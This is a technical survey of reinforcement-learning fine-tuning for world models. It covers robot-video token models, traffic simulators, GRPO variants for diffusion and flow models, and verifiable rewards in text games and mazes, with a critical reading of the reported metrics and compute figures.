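| Model | Videos with repetition | MSE | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
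| After likelihood training | 48.6% | 0.659 | 80.9 | 14.8 |
| Same model, resampled until no repetition | 0.0% | 0.593 | 81.0 | 14.4 |
| 150,000 more likelihood steps | not given | not given | not given | 14.5 |
| After reinforcement learning | 9.9% | 0.486 | 82.4 | 13.4 |

Repetition fell because the update compares videos within a group. Nearly half of the original model's videos repeated frames, so an average group of 16 contained about eight such videos. When the recorded arm moved, these videos scored below the others, and the update made them less likely.

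Reducing repetition accounts for only part of the improvement. Wu and colleagues tested this by discarding each repetitive video from the original model and sampling again until they got one that moved. That lowered LPIPS by 0.4, while reinforcement learning lowered it by 1.4. In the single-frame task, where a video can't freeze, reinforcement learning still lowered LPIPS from 13.0 to 12.2 and MSE from 0.336 to 0.287.

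Wu and colleagues' project page describes the training as four orders of magnitude more efficient, which can only refer to the number of steps. Likelihood training of the seven-frame transformer took 500 GPU hours for 450,000 steps, while reinforcement learning took 10 hours on four GPUs, or 40 GPU hours, for 200 steps. Each reinforcement learning step therefore took as much computation as about 180 likelihood steps. At 900 likelihood steps per GPU hour, the extra 150,000 would have taken about 170 GPU hours. Reinforcement learning achieved almost five times the improvement in LPIPS with about a quarter of that computation, which is a large advantage but far less than a factor of 10,000. It also depended on a model that had already taken 500 GPU hours to train, plus 480 for the tokeniser.

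| GPU hours | One frame | Seven frames |
|---|---|---|
| Tokeniser | 360 | 480 |
| Likelihood training of the transformer | 530 | 500 |
| Reinforcement learning | 14 | 40 |

### What the model gains and loses

As the previous section mentioned, each metric generally improved most when it was itself the reward. This is good evidence that the update works as intended, but it makes a better score on the training metric weak evidence of a better world model. The main results have this problem too, because LPIPS was part of the reward and MSE measures nearly the same thing as the other part, the pixel difference. SSIM is a somewhat more independent check, and it rose by 1.5 points.

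In a further test of where the improvement came from, Wu and colleagues generated up to 100 predictions per input and kept only the one closest to the recording. The trained model's single prediction was better than the original model's best of five, but the original model caught up as the number of samples grew and was ahead by 100 samples.

So the original model could already produce predictions as good as the trained model's, but only rarely. Reinforcement learning made them common. It also removed some unusual predictions that would occasionally have matched the recording better, which is consistent with the loss of variety that the theory predicts. Picking the best of 100 predictions requires the recording, so it can't help predict an unknown future. The trained model is the better choice for a planner that generates one rollout per action, but a developer who wants to see everything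 that might happen to a robot could be better off with the original.

Less variety within the groups also leaves the model less to learn from in further training. Wu and colleagues report that the model typically stopped improving within a few hundred steps.

### Traffic simulators

Developers of self-driving cars test their software in simulated traffic, and many of the simulators now predict tokens too. SMART, an open model from 2024, chooses a movement for every car, cyclist and pedestrian from a list of typical movements, each lasting half a second. Its small version has only 7 million parameters. Like the robot model, it learns by maximizing the likelihood of recorded data, and errors build up in its rollouts, so cars drift off the road or hit each other.

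Waymo, a self-driving car company, runs an annual challenge for such models. A model receives a map and 1.1 seconds of recorded traffic and must generate 32 versions of the next 8 seconds, each with up to 128 road users. In an early use of reinforcement learning on this task, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2024) trained a model to reduce the distance between the simulated and recorded paths, which improved the overall score and the collision rate. Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026) object in *RLFTSim* that this objective can teach bad driving. If a simulated car gets into a dangerous situation that isn't in the recording, swerving back to the recorded path may be the least realistic response.

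Waymo's realism score is more forgiving. For each road user, a program collects a feature such as speed over all 32 simulations and all time steps, sorts the values into 20 bins, and checks how often the simulations fall into the bins that the recording occupies. The full score is

$$\sum_d w_d \left[\prod_{(a,t)} \hat{P}_{d,a}(k^*_{d,a,t})\right]^{1/|V|},$$

where $\hat{P}_{d,a}$ is the share of simulated values of feature $d$ for road user $a$ in each bin, $k^*_{d,a,t}$ is the recorded bin at time $t$, $|V|$ is the number of recorded values and $w_d$ is the feature's weight. In the 2025 version, collisions and driving off the road each have a weight of 0.25. The other eight features, among them speed, distance to other road users and running red lights, share the remaining half.

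This score applies to a set of simulations, whereas the robot reward applies to each video alone, but it still doesn't fully protect variety. Suppose a car keeps to a high speed in 60% of cases and a low one in 40%. The speed part of the score is then the share of simulations that match the recording. Its average is highest when all 32 simulations show the high speed, as in the drawer example.

#### Choosing what to subtract

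*Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Pei, Shi and Shen, 2025) uses the realism score directly as the reward. Its system, SMART-R1, subtracts a fixed 0.77 from each simulation's score instead of comparing samples within a group. That value is roughly the model's average score before reinforcement learning, so training makes simulations that score above it more probable and those that score below it less probable. Supervised training comes before and after the reinforcement learning, the second time to bring the model back towards the recorded data. During supervised training, the model generates its own rollout, but at each step it takes whichever of its most likely movements is closest to the recording.

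On a 2% sample of the validation scenes, the realism score was 0.7734 after the first round of supervised training. Adding reinforcement learning raised it to 0.7740, and the second supervised round raised it to 0.7746. Two supervised rounds without reinforcement learning in between gave 0.7730. Ordinary GRPO lowered the score to 0.7701, and PPO lowered it to 0.7611. Pei and colleagues blame GRPO's group average, which they consider an unreliable estimate of the expected reward.

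Later experiments suggest a different explanation. In *Learning Rollout from Sampling*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) also found that ordinary GRPO made SMART worse, lowering its score from 0.7654 to 0.7619. When they kept the group average but stopped dividing by the standard deviation, the score rose to 0.7675. The threshold method of Pei and colleagues also leaves out this division. Both results are consistent with the problem described above, in which the division turns small, noisy differences into large updates. But a fixed threshold doesn't account for how widely scenes differ in difficulty. Wang and colleagues found average scores of around 0.90 in the easiest scenes and 0.54 in the hardest, so with a threshold of 0.77, nearly every simulation of an easy scene would count as good and nearly every simulation of a hard one as bad.

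The evidence for these comparisons is weak. Ahmadi and colleagues report a standard error of about 0.0003 for a realism score measured on all 44,097 validation scenes, which implies about 0.002 on a 2% sample. Testing every method on the same scenes cancels some of that noise, but a gain of 0.0006 remains uncertain. Wang and colleagues averaged five runs and report spreads of 0.01 to 0.03. If these are in the same units as the scores, they are larger than the differences between methods.

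Oddly, the reward is also higher for collisions far from the recorded path than for collisions on it. It multiplies a term for closeness to the recorded path by 1, or by −1 if the car collides. A colliding car exactly on the path therefore gets −1, while one far from it gets almost 0.

#### Dividing credit within a group

The realism score needs many simulations at once, which leaves open how much each deserves. Ahmadi and Schofield (2025), in *RLFTSim*, had already trained on realism metrics for Waymo's 2025 challenge, where they took second place. The full 2026 paper calculates how the score changes when one simulation is left out:

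$$R_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} S_{-j} - S_{-i},$$

where $S_{-i}$ is the realism score of the group without simulation $i$. Suppose that leaving out each of four simulations in turn gives scores of 0.770, 0.774, 0.768 and 0.776. Their mean is 0.772, so the rewards are +0.002, −0.002, +0.004 and −0.004. The third simulation earns the most because the group is worst without it. This method can reward a simulation for showing a plausible movement that the others missed, which a separate score for each simulation can't do.

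Ahmadi and colleagues prove that the resulting gradient is unbiased for the expected score of $N-1$ simulations. They also show that the variance of the reward falls with the square of the group size, but levels off if each simulation receives its own realism score. In their tests on the full validation set, the leave-one-out reward raised realism from 0.7804 to 0.7830, compared with 0.7821 for individual scores. A paired test over all scenes confirmed the difference.

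The table gives the results on Waymo's test set. Wang and colleagues used a different version of the metric, so their scores are not comparable with the others.

| Method | Source of the reward | Without reinforcement learning | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pei and colleagues | Realism score minus 0.77 | 0.7846 | 0.7858 |
| Wang and colleagues | Distance and collisions, minus the group mean | 0.7591 | 0.7675 |
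| Ahmadi and colleagues | Contribution to the group's realism score | 0.7824 | 0.7867 |

Differences in the starting models explain part of the variation in gains. Pei and colleagues report a small gain over a system that had the same kind of supervised training on its own rollouts. Wang and colleagues started from plain SMART. When they applied their method to a model that had already had such supervised training, the score rose only from 0.7687 to 0.7688. Supervised training on a traffic model's own rollouts can therefore provide much of the improvement that reinforcement learning does.

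#### The same trade-offs as in video

The same two patterns from the robot experiment appeared in a traffic experiment. Ahmadi and colleagues compared several rewards on a fifth of the validation scenes. The original model had a collision in 5.67% of cases and a realism score of 0.7769. Rewarding realism reduced collisions to 4.53% and raised the score to 0.7818. A reward that only punished collisions and driving off the road led to slightly fewer of both than the realism reward did, but left the realism score at 0.7769. Adding distance from the recorded path to that reward cut the average distance from 2.59 to 2.39 metres, the lowest of any version.

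The average simulation came closer to the recording, but the closest of the 32 moved slightly further away, from 1.30 to 1.32 metres. The robot result showed the same pattern, with a better typical prediction and a slightly worse best one. Pei and colleagues also saw this distance rise on their validation sample during reinforcement learning, from 1.398 to 1.422 metres, although their finished system did better on the test set than the supervised system they compared it with. Wang and colleagues found that their model had become much more certain of its next movement. They interpret this drop in entropy as the model resolving its uncertainty in difficult scenes, but it can equally mean that the model has stopped considering some movements.

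The same update can also make a simulator follow instructions. Ahmadi and colleagues picked 100 scenes in which a car could plausibly do something different from the recording, such as turn left instead of going straight. They gave the model a destination in each scene and added a small reward for reaching it. The update has nothing to reinforce if the model never reaches a destination, so they also created training examples whose destinations were places that simulated cars had already reached. The share of cars passing within two metres of the destination rose from 43% to between 51% and 75%, depending on the version. Realism fell slightly in most versions.

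The gains in realism soon leveled off. Training on the realism reward closed about 9% of the gap between the original model's score and 0.8293, the score for the recorded traffic itself. The model's score peaked after half a pass through the training data and then declined a little. Ahmadi and colleagues suggest that the metric may be partly responsible. They also tried a weaker version of SMART that had seen the recordings only once. Reinforcement learning raised its score much more, from 0.7507 to 0.7642, but not to the 0.7769 that the fully trained model reached through likelihood training alone.

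## How does it work on diffusion models and long videos?

GRPO requires several different outputs for the same input, along with the probability of each. A model that samples tokens provides both. Diffusion and flow models generate by removing noise instead of sampling tokens, so they have no token probabilities for GRPO to use.

Computing the probability that a diffusion model will generate a particular clip is impractical. Many sequences of partly denoised clips can lead to the same final clip, and a program would have to add up the probabilities of all of them. *VGGRPO* (2026), which trains video generators to keep a scene's geometry consistent, calls this sum intractable.

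Flow models have a further problem, which is that they leave nothing to chance after the start. During training, a program mixes a clean sample $z_0$ with noise $\epsilon$,

$$z_k = (1-k)\,z_0 + k\,\epsilon,$$

where the noise level $k$ runs from 0 to 1. The network learns to estimate the velocity $v = \epsilon - z_0$, the direction from data to noise. To generate a clip, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly takes a small step of size $h$ in the opposite direction:

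$$z_{k-h} = z_k - h\,v_\theta(z_k, k, q).$$

Here $q$ is the input, which for a world model is the earlier frames and the action. Each step has only one possible outcome, so the same starting noise always leads to the same clip, and an update can't make a good step more probable than its alternatives.

### Treating each denoising step as an action

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced DDPO, which treats denoising as a series of decisions. The state consists of the current noisy sample, its noise level and the input. The action is the next, slightly cleaner sample. The reward is zero until the last step, when a program scores the finished image.

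DDPO works with samplers that add a little fresh noise at every step. The next sample then follows a normal distribution centred on the network's prediction, and its probability is easy to compute. *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* (2025) gives the resulting policy gradient, which in the notation used here is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z_{k-h}\mid z_k, q)\; R(z_0)\right].$$

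Two groups brought GRPO to flow models in May 2025: Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, and Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DanceGRPO*. Both make the sampler random. The Flow-GRPO version of a step is

$$z_{k-h} = z_k - h\left[v_\theta + \frac{\sigma_k^2}{2k}\,\hat\epsilon\right] + \sigma_k\sqrt{h}\;\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is fresh random noise, $\sigma_k$ sets its strength, and $\hat\epsilon = z_k + (1-k)v_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the noise already in the sample. Adding fresh noise alone would leave the sample too noisy, so the formula also removes more of the old noise. With small steps and an accurate network, the two changes balance. Individual clips take different paths, but the distribution of samples at each noise level, called the marginal, is the same as before.

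Each step now has a probability:

$$\log p_\theta(z_{k-h}\mid z_k,q) = -\frac{\lVert z_{k-h}-\mu_\theta\rVert^2}{2\sigma_k^2 h} + \text{constant},$$

where $\mu_\theta$ is the result of the step without the fresh noise. Suppose that for one number in the clip $\mu_\theta$ is 0.30, and the noise happens to move it to 0.52. If the finished clip scores above its group's average, the update shifts the network's prediction towards 0.52. If it scores below, the prediction shifts the other way. Over many clips, the shifts that come from irrelevant noise cancel out, and those that improve the result add up.

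The rest of GRPO carries over, with denoising steps in place of tokens. The KL penalty becomes a weighted squared difference between the velocities predicted by the trained and reference models. Every step of a sample receives the same advantage (*Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization*, 2025), as every token did in the video model of Wu and colleagues.

### Noise and cost

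Training depends heavily on the strength of the noise. Liu and colleagues set it to $\sigma_k = a\sqrt{k/(1-k)}$ and tried several values of $a$. At 0.1 the samples were too similar and the reward rose slowly. Learning was fastest at 0.7, and raising $a$ to 1.0 brought no further benefit. With still more noise, the images were so degraded that every reward was zero and training failed.

Generating samples takes much of the training time, but the samples don't have to look good. Liu and colleagues cut the number of denoising steps during training from 40 to 10, which made training more than four times as fast without lowering the final reward. Images made in 10 random steps have blurred details and shifted colours, but they are good enough for training because GRPO only compares them with each other. The finished model still uses 40 steps.

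Xue and colleagues applied their version to video as well as images. They started every video in a group from the same noise, because different starting noise made video training unstable and led to reward hacking. The videos in a group therefore differed only because of the noise added during denoising. To save computation, they trained on only some of the denoising steps, but text-to-video training still used 64 H800 GPUs. The motion score of HunyuanVideo, an open video generator, rose from 1.37 to 3.85, but the same model provided both this score and the training reward.

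The same conversion works on a world model. *Reinforcement Learning with Inverse Rewards for World Model Post-Training* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2025) uses it in the diffusion version of RLIR to further train NFD, a model that generates Minecraft gameplay from a player's keyboard and mouse actions. The model converged after about 1,000 training samples.

### Counting objects and spelling words

Researchers first tested these methods on images, where some requests are easy to check. Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open image generator, on prompts such as "a photo of four giraffes". An object detector finds the giraffes in the image, and a program computes

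$$R = 1 - \frac{|N_{\text{generated}} - N_{\text{requested}}|}{N_{\text{requested}}}.$$

If the model is asked for four giraffes, drawing three or five earns a reward of 0.75. In another task, the model has to draw a sign with a given text. The reward falls with each letter that would have to change to correct the sign, so "STOD" instead of "STOP" also earns 0.75.

Training used 24 GPUs and groups of 24 images. The table shows the share of correct results, except for the signs, where it shows the average reward. GenEval is a benchmark of prompts about the number, colour and position of objects.

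| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval, overall | 63% | 95% |
| Counting | 50% | 95% |
| Relative position | 24% | 99% |
| Text on signs | 59% | 92% |
| GenEval with 20 kinds of object not seen in training | 64% | 90% |
| Five or six objects, after training on two to four | 13% | 48% |

The last two rows are the best evidence that the model learned something general. It handled new kinds of object almost as well as familiar ones, but it still failed about half the time when asked for more objects than it had been trained on.

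The model reached 95% on GenEval with or without the KL penalty, but without it, a separate measure of image quality fell from 4.07 to 2.77. With the penalty, it fell only to 4.01, though training took longer. Xue and colleagues, whose rewards came mostly from models of human preference, found that leaving the penalty out made little difference, and they omit it by default. When Liu and colleagues used such a reward without the penalty, image quality held up but the images converged on a single style, which is easy to miss in an average quality score.

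*Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes rapid growth in this research since mid-2025, with applications to video, 3D objects, speech and models that control robots. Much of the later work aims to make training more efficient. *OP-GRPO* (2026), for example, adapts GRPO to train on samples from earlier versions of the model and corrects for their mismatch with the current one.

### Learning from finished samples

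Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, do without step probabilities altogether. Their method stays close to ordinary diffusion training. The model generates a group of samples, and a program scores them and converts each score to a number $r$ between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means average for the group. Training then ignores how the model arrived at each sample. It mixes the finished sample with new noise and asks the network for the velocity, as it would with a recording. The loss is

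$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r\,\lVert v^+ - v\rVert^2 + (1-r)\,\lVert v^- - v\rVert^2\,\right],$$

$$v^+ = (1-b)\,v_{\text{old}} + b\,v_\theta, \qquad v^- = (1+b)\,v_{\text{old}} - b\,v_\theta.$$

Here $v$ is the correct velocity for the noised sample, $v_{\text{old}}$ is the velocity predicted by the copy of the model that generated the sample, and $b$ controls the size of the change.

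With $b=1$, $v^+$ is the network's prediction, and $v^-$ is its mirror image across the old prediction. Suppose the old prediction is 0 and the correct velocity is 1. For a sample with $r=1$, the loss is smallest when the network predicts 1, so it learns to produce such samples more often. With $r=0$, the best prediction is −1, directly away from the sample. With $r=0.5$, the best prediction is 0, so the network doesn't change.

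In practice, the same noisy input could have come from many different samples, some good and some bad. Zheng and colleagues prove that the ideal network then predicts

$$v^* = v_{\text{old}} + \frac{2}{b}\,\Delta, \qquad \Delta = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r\,(v - v_{\text{old}})\mid z_k\right].$$

The vector $\Delta$ points from the average sample towards the high-scoring ones. A smaller $b$ gives a larger shift. In experiments, training was stable with $b$ near 1, and the reward rose faster with $b = 0.1$.

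This update doesn't solve the loss of variety described earlier. In an idealised version, each round multiplies the probability of every outcome by its expected reward. If the reward is for matching the recording, the model shows the drawer that opens in 60% of cases opening 69% of the time after one round and 99% after ten.

#### Speed and stability

On four image tasks, Zheng and colleagues found their method 3 to 25 times faster than Flow-GRPO in actual running time. It reached 98% on GenEval in about 1,000 iterations, while Flow-GRPO took more than 5,000 to reach 95%.

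Zheng and colleagues report in their abstract that the score rose from 24% to 98%, which makes the improvement look larger than it is. Image generators normally use classifier-free guidance, which runs the network with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference between the two outputs. They turned it off, which lowered the starting score from 63% to 24%. The trained model no longer needs guidance, so it runs the network once per step instead of twice.

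Without the term for poorly scored samples, the method's reward collapsed almost immediately. The collapse may depend on the set-up, because Liu and colleagues saw steady but smaller gains when they fine-tuned only on the best image in each group. Training also became unstable when, after every round, the newest model replaced the copy that generates samples. Zheng and colleagues therefore move the copy only part of the way toward the newest model, taking large steps at first and smaller ones later.

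| | Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO | DiffusionNFT |
|---|---|---|
| What training uses | Every noisy intermediate sample it updates on, with its probability | Finished samples and their scores |
| Sampler during training | Must add noise at each step | Any |
| Source of variation | Noise at each step | Starting noise is enough |
| Main controls on stability | Noise strength, clipping, sometimes a KL penalty | Slow-moving copy, size of $b$ |

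Zheng and colleagues also object that a policy gradient trains the network only for the steps of one sampler, so the network may no longer denoise properly with any other. This caused little trouble in the Flow-GRPO experiments, where the model trained with 10 random steps and performed well with 40 deterministic ones. *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) has since extended DiffusionNFT to models that predict an average velocity over a longer stretch of denoising.

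### Why long videos fall apart

Exposure bias, described earlier for token models, also affects diffusion world models. *Video Generation Models* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the resulting faults may not show up in a short clip.

Ctrl-World, a diffusion world model for robot arms, is a typical case. It receives a compressed history of six frames and a series of arm positions, and generates the next five frames from three cameras at once, two facing the scene and one on the robot's wrist. The new frames then enter the history for the next clip. Within seconds of such a rollout, a bowl can turn into a blob.

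*Persistent Robot World Models* (Bardhan, Drozdik and colleagues, 2026) trained Ctrl-World on its own rollouts to correct this. An image generator can produce a group of images to compare from one prompt, but two rollouts of a world model soon have different histories, so their next clips can't be compared directly. The researchers therefore paused a rollout and had the model continue it in 16 different ways from the same history.

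### Sixteen continuations of one history

Each training step starts from a single recorded moment. The model generates a random number of clips from it, between zero and nine, and each clip becomes part of the history for the next. As the number of clips increases, the history goes from nearly clean to full of the model's own errors. The model then generates 16 candidates for the next clip.

A program compares every frame of each candidate with the recorded frame from the same camera. It averages the results over the five frames and three cameras and computes

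$$R = -\text{LPIPS} + \text{SSIM} + \tfrac{1}{32}\,\text{PSNR}.$$

PSNR is a logarithmic measure of pixel error, and higher is better. Dividing it by 32 brings it to about the same scale as the other two. The program then converts the rewards to values of $r$ by comparing the candidates with each other, and the update uses only the five best and five worst.

Sharing the prefix saves a lot of computation. An average step generates 4.5 clips of prefix and 16 candidates, or 20.5 clips in total. Sixteen separate rollouts of the same length would require 88 clips.

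The update uses the DiffusionNFT loss, but compares clean frames instead of velocities because Ctrl-World predicts clean frames. Bardhan and colleagues prove that the same guarantee holds with this change. Training keeps most of the network fixed and updates only the part that processes the actions and a set of small added matrices.

The loss also needs a reference model to supply the old prediction. The paper calls this model frozen, and the proof assumes that it never changes. In the actual algorithm, it receives no gradients but moves towards the trained model after each update. This lets the shifts add up, whereas a fixed reference would limit how far training can go. An added KL penalty, meant to keep the trained model near its starting point, slightly improved five of six measures.

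After a long generated prefix, comparing the candidates with a recording can reward the wrong continuation. If a cup has become blurred in the prefix, a candidate that restores it rightly earns a high reward. But if a drawer stuck in the prefix and opened in the recording, the highest reward goes to a candidate in which the drawer is suddenly open. Ahmadi and colleagues raised the same objection to rewarding simulated cars for returning to their recorded path.

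### Results on robot rollouts

Training took two days on eight H200 GPUs, or 384 GPU hours. The table shows averages over rollouts of 14 clips (about 11 seconds) on recordings from DROID, a large collection of robot demonstrations.

| Camera | Model | SSIM | PSNR | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External | Ctrl-World | 0.84 | 23.02 | 0.081 |
| External | After reinforcement learning | 0.86 | 24.42 | 0.070 |
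| Wrist | Ctrl-World | 0.62 | 17.80 | 0.310 |
| Wrist | After reinforcement learning | 0.67 | 19.39 | 0.277 |

The trained model did better on about 98% of the validation samples. All three measures were part of the reward, so eight experts also compared pairs of videos, with the recording alongside. They preferred the trained model 174 times and the original 43 times. The improvement extended beyond the background. On the pixels that showed the manipulated objects, LPIPS from the external cameras fell by 16%. Both models still got worse over the rollout, but the trained one did so more slowly.

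The method also worked on RT-1, the dataset Wu and colleagues used for their token model. In rollouts of ten clips, a diffusion model's LPIPS fell from 0.168 to 0.131.

A further experiment asked how much of this was due to reinforcement learning. Bardhan and colleagues trained another copy of the model on its own histories, but with ordinary regression towards the recorded frames and no rewards. Over ten clips it came close to the main model:

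| Training on the model's own history | External PSNR | External LPIPS | Wrist PSNR | Wrist LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression towards the recording | 25.35 | 0.119 | 20.17 | 0.338 |
| Reinforcement learning | 25.52 | 0.116 | 20.40 | 0.338 |

The difference of 0.17 in external PSNR is small next to the gain of 1.40 over the original model, although that gain comes from longer rollouts. Most of the improvement probably comes from training the model on its own errors, with or without a reward. The results from the traffic simulators were similar. But reinforcement learning was faster, reaching a higher reward after 240 steps than regression did after 2,400.

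A fixed prefix of three clips was slightly better than a random one for the wrist camera and about equal for the other cameras. Groups of four candidates did slightly better on every measure than groups of 16 after the same number of updates. With 16 candidates, training on only the two best and two worst helped.

### Updating only the last clip

Bardhan and colleagues update the model using only the clip after the prefix. The prefix serves only as input, and the model receives no correction for the mistakes it made there. *WorldCycle* uses a similar shortcut from an earlier method called WorldCompass. It generates up to 16 clips and computes a reward over the whole rollout, but sends gradients through only the last clip.

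Giving gradients only to the last clip saves memory, because updating a network requires storing the intermediate results of the calculation for every clip that receives gradients. An update then needs about as much memory as training on a single clip, however long the rollout. *WorldCycle* also uses a DiffusionNFT-style loss instead of DanceGRPO for its long rollouts, because a policy gradient would have to track a probability for every denoising step and often makes the rollouts less varied.

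The shortcut makes it harder to identify which clip caused an error. Suppose a cup starts to lose its shape in the third clip and has vanished by the tenth. An update to the tenth clip can teach the model to cope with flawed earlier clips, but not to avoid the small error in the third clip that led to the cup vanishing. Prefixes of random length partly make up for this, since the third clip is the last one in some training steps. Even then, its reward covers only its own frames, so an error that is barely visible at first hardly lowers the reward.

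A reward over the whole rollout counts the later damage, but it can credit the wrong clip. If two rollouts differ because the cup disappeared early in one of them, an update to their last clips reinforces or discourages frames that didn't cause the difference. Continuing all candidates from a shared history avoids this, because they then differ only in the clip that the update changes.

Bardhan and colleagues tested whether looking further ahead would help by letting each candidate run for three clips instead of one. The results were slightly worse, with an external LPIPS of 0.1169 compared with 0.1162. They suggest that errors building up in the longer candidates made the reward noisier.

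## Which rewards count as verifiable?

Researchers use the word "verifiable" for checks as different as a comparison of two texts and LPIPS, which relies on a neural network. For language models it usually has a stricter meaning, an exact check of correctness by a program. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), such a reward can fail in only one way, when an answer passes the check without being correct. Rewards for world models can fail in more ways than that, and three questions help to tell them apart:

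- Is the target fixed independently of the model?
- Is the checker exact, or is it a trained model itself?
- Does passing the check mean that the prediction is what users want?

A recorded frame is a fixed target because the model cannot change it. In test-time reinforcement learning, a method for language models, the target is the majority vote of the model's own answers, so a model that keeps giving the same wrong answer gets a high reward. The table applies the questions to four rewards from earlier sections.

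| Reward | Target | Checker | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match with a recorded game state | Fixed | Exact | The prediction is correct |
| Average pixel difference | Fixed | Exact | Most pixels are close, but a small object may be missing |
| LPIPS | Fixed | Trained network | The frame looks similar overall, but a small object may be missing |
| Preference reward model | None for a new video | Trained network | People would probably like the video |

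Verifiability is a matter of degree. LPIPS compares a prediction with a real recording using a frozen network, so the same frame always gets the same score. But the network learned which differences matter, and it may have learned this imperfectly. The pixel difference has no learned parts, so it avoids that problem, but it is worse at detecting blur. Wu and colleagues, who used both on robot video, acknowledge that such metrics don't fully capture what users want. They expect that physical rules and consistency over time will need more elaborate rewards.

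### Exact matches in text games

The text-game experiment in RLVR-World comes closest to the strict meaning of "verifiable". Its dataset has 76,369 transitions from 31 games, with 2,954 of those transitions selected for testing. A language model with 1.5 billion parameters reads the rules, the current state and an action, then lists every object whose properties change, along with the game's score and whether the task is complete. Before reinforcement learning, the model trained on 4,237 correct answers that Wu and colleagues collected from the much larger DeepSeek-R1 on a budget of \$40.

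Besides the all-or-nothing (binary) reward of 1 or 0 described earlier, they tried one that gives partial credit:

$$R = 0.1\,a_{\text{all}} + 1.0\,a_{\text{changed}} + 0.2\,c,$$

where $a_{\text{all}}$ is the share of all properties that the model predicts correctly, $a_{\text{changed}}$ is the same share among the properties that should change, and $c$ is the binary reward.

Suppose a game has 20 properties and an action should change two of them. A model that gets one of those two and the other 18 right earns 0.095 + 0.5, or 0.595. A fully correct answer earns 1.3. The answer "nothing changes" gets 18 of the 20 properties right but earns only 0.09, because $a_{\text{all}}$ has so little weight. With a weight of 1, the same answer would earn 0.9.

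| Model | Nothing changes | Something changes | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised training | 38.9% | 24.2% | 32.9% |
| Binary reward | 73.6% | 33.1% | 57.0% |
| Weighted reward | 83.7% | 33.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-4, for comparison | 73.9% | 51.6% | 64.8% |

The overall scores combine two kinds of case with very different results. Judging by these scores, nothing changes in about 59% of the test cases, and those cases account for about 85% of the gain from the binary reward. A program that always answered "nothing changes" would score about 59% overall, more than the model trained on the binary reward, provided it also got the game's score and the task's completion right. The cases in which an action changes something matter most for planning, and in those the small model remained far behind GPT-4.

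The experiment also can't show how much the partial credit helped, because the two runs used different data. For every 100 cases with a change, the binary run had 40 without one and the weighted run had 5. Wu and colleagues found that adding unchanged cases improved accuracy on those cases and reduced it on cases with a change. The weighted run's data should therefore have raised its accuracy on cases with a change, yet that accuracy was only 0.7 points higher than the binary run's.

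For web pages, full matches would be too rare, so the reward measures overlap. A program lists the page elements that an action added, removed or updated, and compares this list with the changes the model predicted. The reward is the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted changes that are correct (precision) with the share of real changes that the model predicted (recall). After reinforcement learning, F1 rose from 49.9% to 65.1% and precision from 49.0% to 72.8%, on a test set of only about 70 examples.

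Each element must match exactly, including its identification number, which can be stricter than the model's users need. If the model predicts that a page will show "Vortex Running Shoes" but gives the wrong number, it gets no reward for that element, even though a shopping agent could have used the prediction.

### Following the ball through a maze

A program can also check a generated video against the rules of a puzzle. The puzzle models in this section receive an image and a task and choose the moves themselves, so they aren't strictly world models. But as with any rule-based reward for video, the program has to work out what happened from the pixels.

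In *Wan-R1*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to generate videos of a ball rolling through a maze. They started with supervised training of Wan2.2-TI2V-5B, an open flow model with 5 billion parameters, on solved mazes. They then trained it on groups of eight videos with Flow-GRPO, a method developed by a different Liu and colleagues. The mazes came from VR-Bench, which *Reasoning via Video* (2025) introduced. The benchmark has five types of puzzle, including Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares.

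To compute the reward, a tracker follows the ball from frame to frame, and a program compares its path with the shortest solution:

$$R = 0.3\,R_{\text{exact}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{path}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{maze}}.$$

$R_{\text{exact}}$ is 1 if every step matches the solution and 0 otherwise. $R_{\text{path}}$ is the share of steps that the ball completes before its first mistake. $R_{\text{maze}}$ is the share of background pixels that stay close to their values in the first frame. According to Liu and colleagues, this last term stops the model from earning a high score by removing walls.

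Suppose the solution has ten steps, and the ball takes a wrong turn after six while 95% of the background stays the same. The reward is 0 + 0.30 + 0.19, or 0.49. If the ball had followed all ten steps, the reward would have been 0.99.

| Share of exact solutions | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Regular maze | 33.3% | 61.1% |
| Irregular maze | 56.9% | 47.9% |
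| Maze with traps | 38.9% | 90.3% |
| 3D maze | 65.3% | 94.4% |
| Sokoban | 4.2% | 30.6% |

The gains were large on four of the five puzzles, but the score on irregular mazes fell by nine points. The paper's text nevertheless describes the improvement as consistent across all types. Reinforcement learning also helped with harder mazes than the model had trained on. After training only on easy 3D mazes, the supervised model solved 4.2% of hard ones exactly, and the one trained with reinforcement learning solved 91.7%.

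The score on 3D mazes fell only to 79.2% with new colours and textures, but the score on mazes with traps fell from 90.3% to zero. The reinforced model has identical scores for two different new textures in all five puzzles, so one set of figures is probably a mistake.

Reinforcement learning barely changed how often the ball reached the goal. On regular mazes, the ball reached it in 76.4% of videos before training and 75.0% after, and the rate changed just as little on the other maze types. So training mainly taught the model to take the shortest route. The reward favors this because a longer but legal route earns no credit after the point where it leaves the solution. Someone who only needs a valid route would see little improvement.

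The solution is a fixed target, but the check is less exact than comparing texts because the tracker can lose the ball. Liu and colleagues used an even less exact check in a second experiment, on videos of a four-legged robot walking to a target. A frozen vision network (DINOv2 or CLIP) turns each generated frame and each recorded frame into a list of numbers, and the reward measures how similar the lists are. Half of the reward comes from the average similarity of the frames, and the rest comes from the timing of the movement and the first and last frames.

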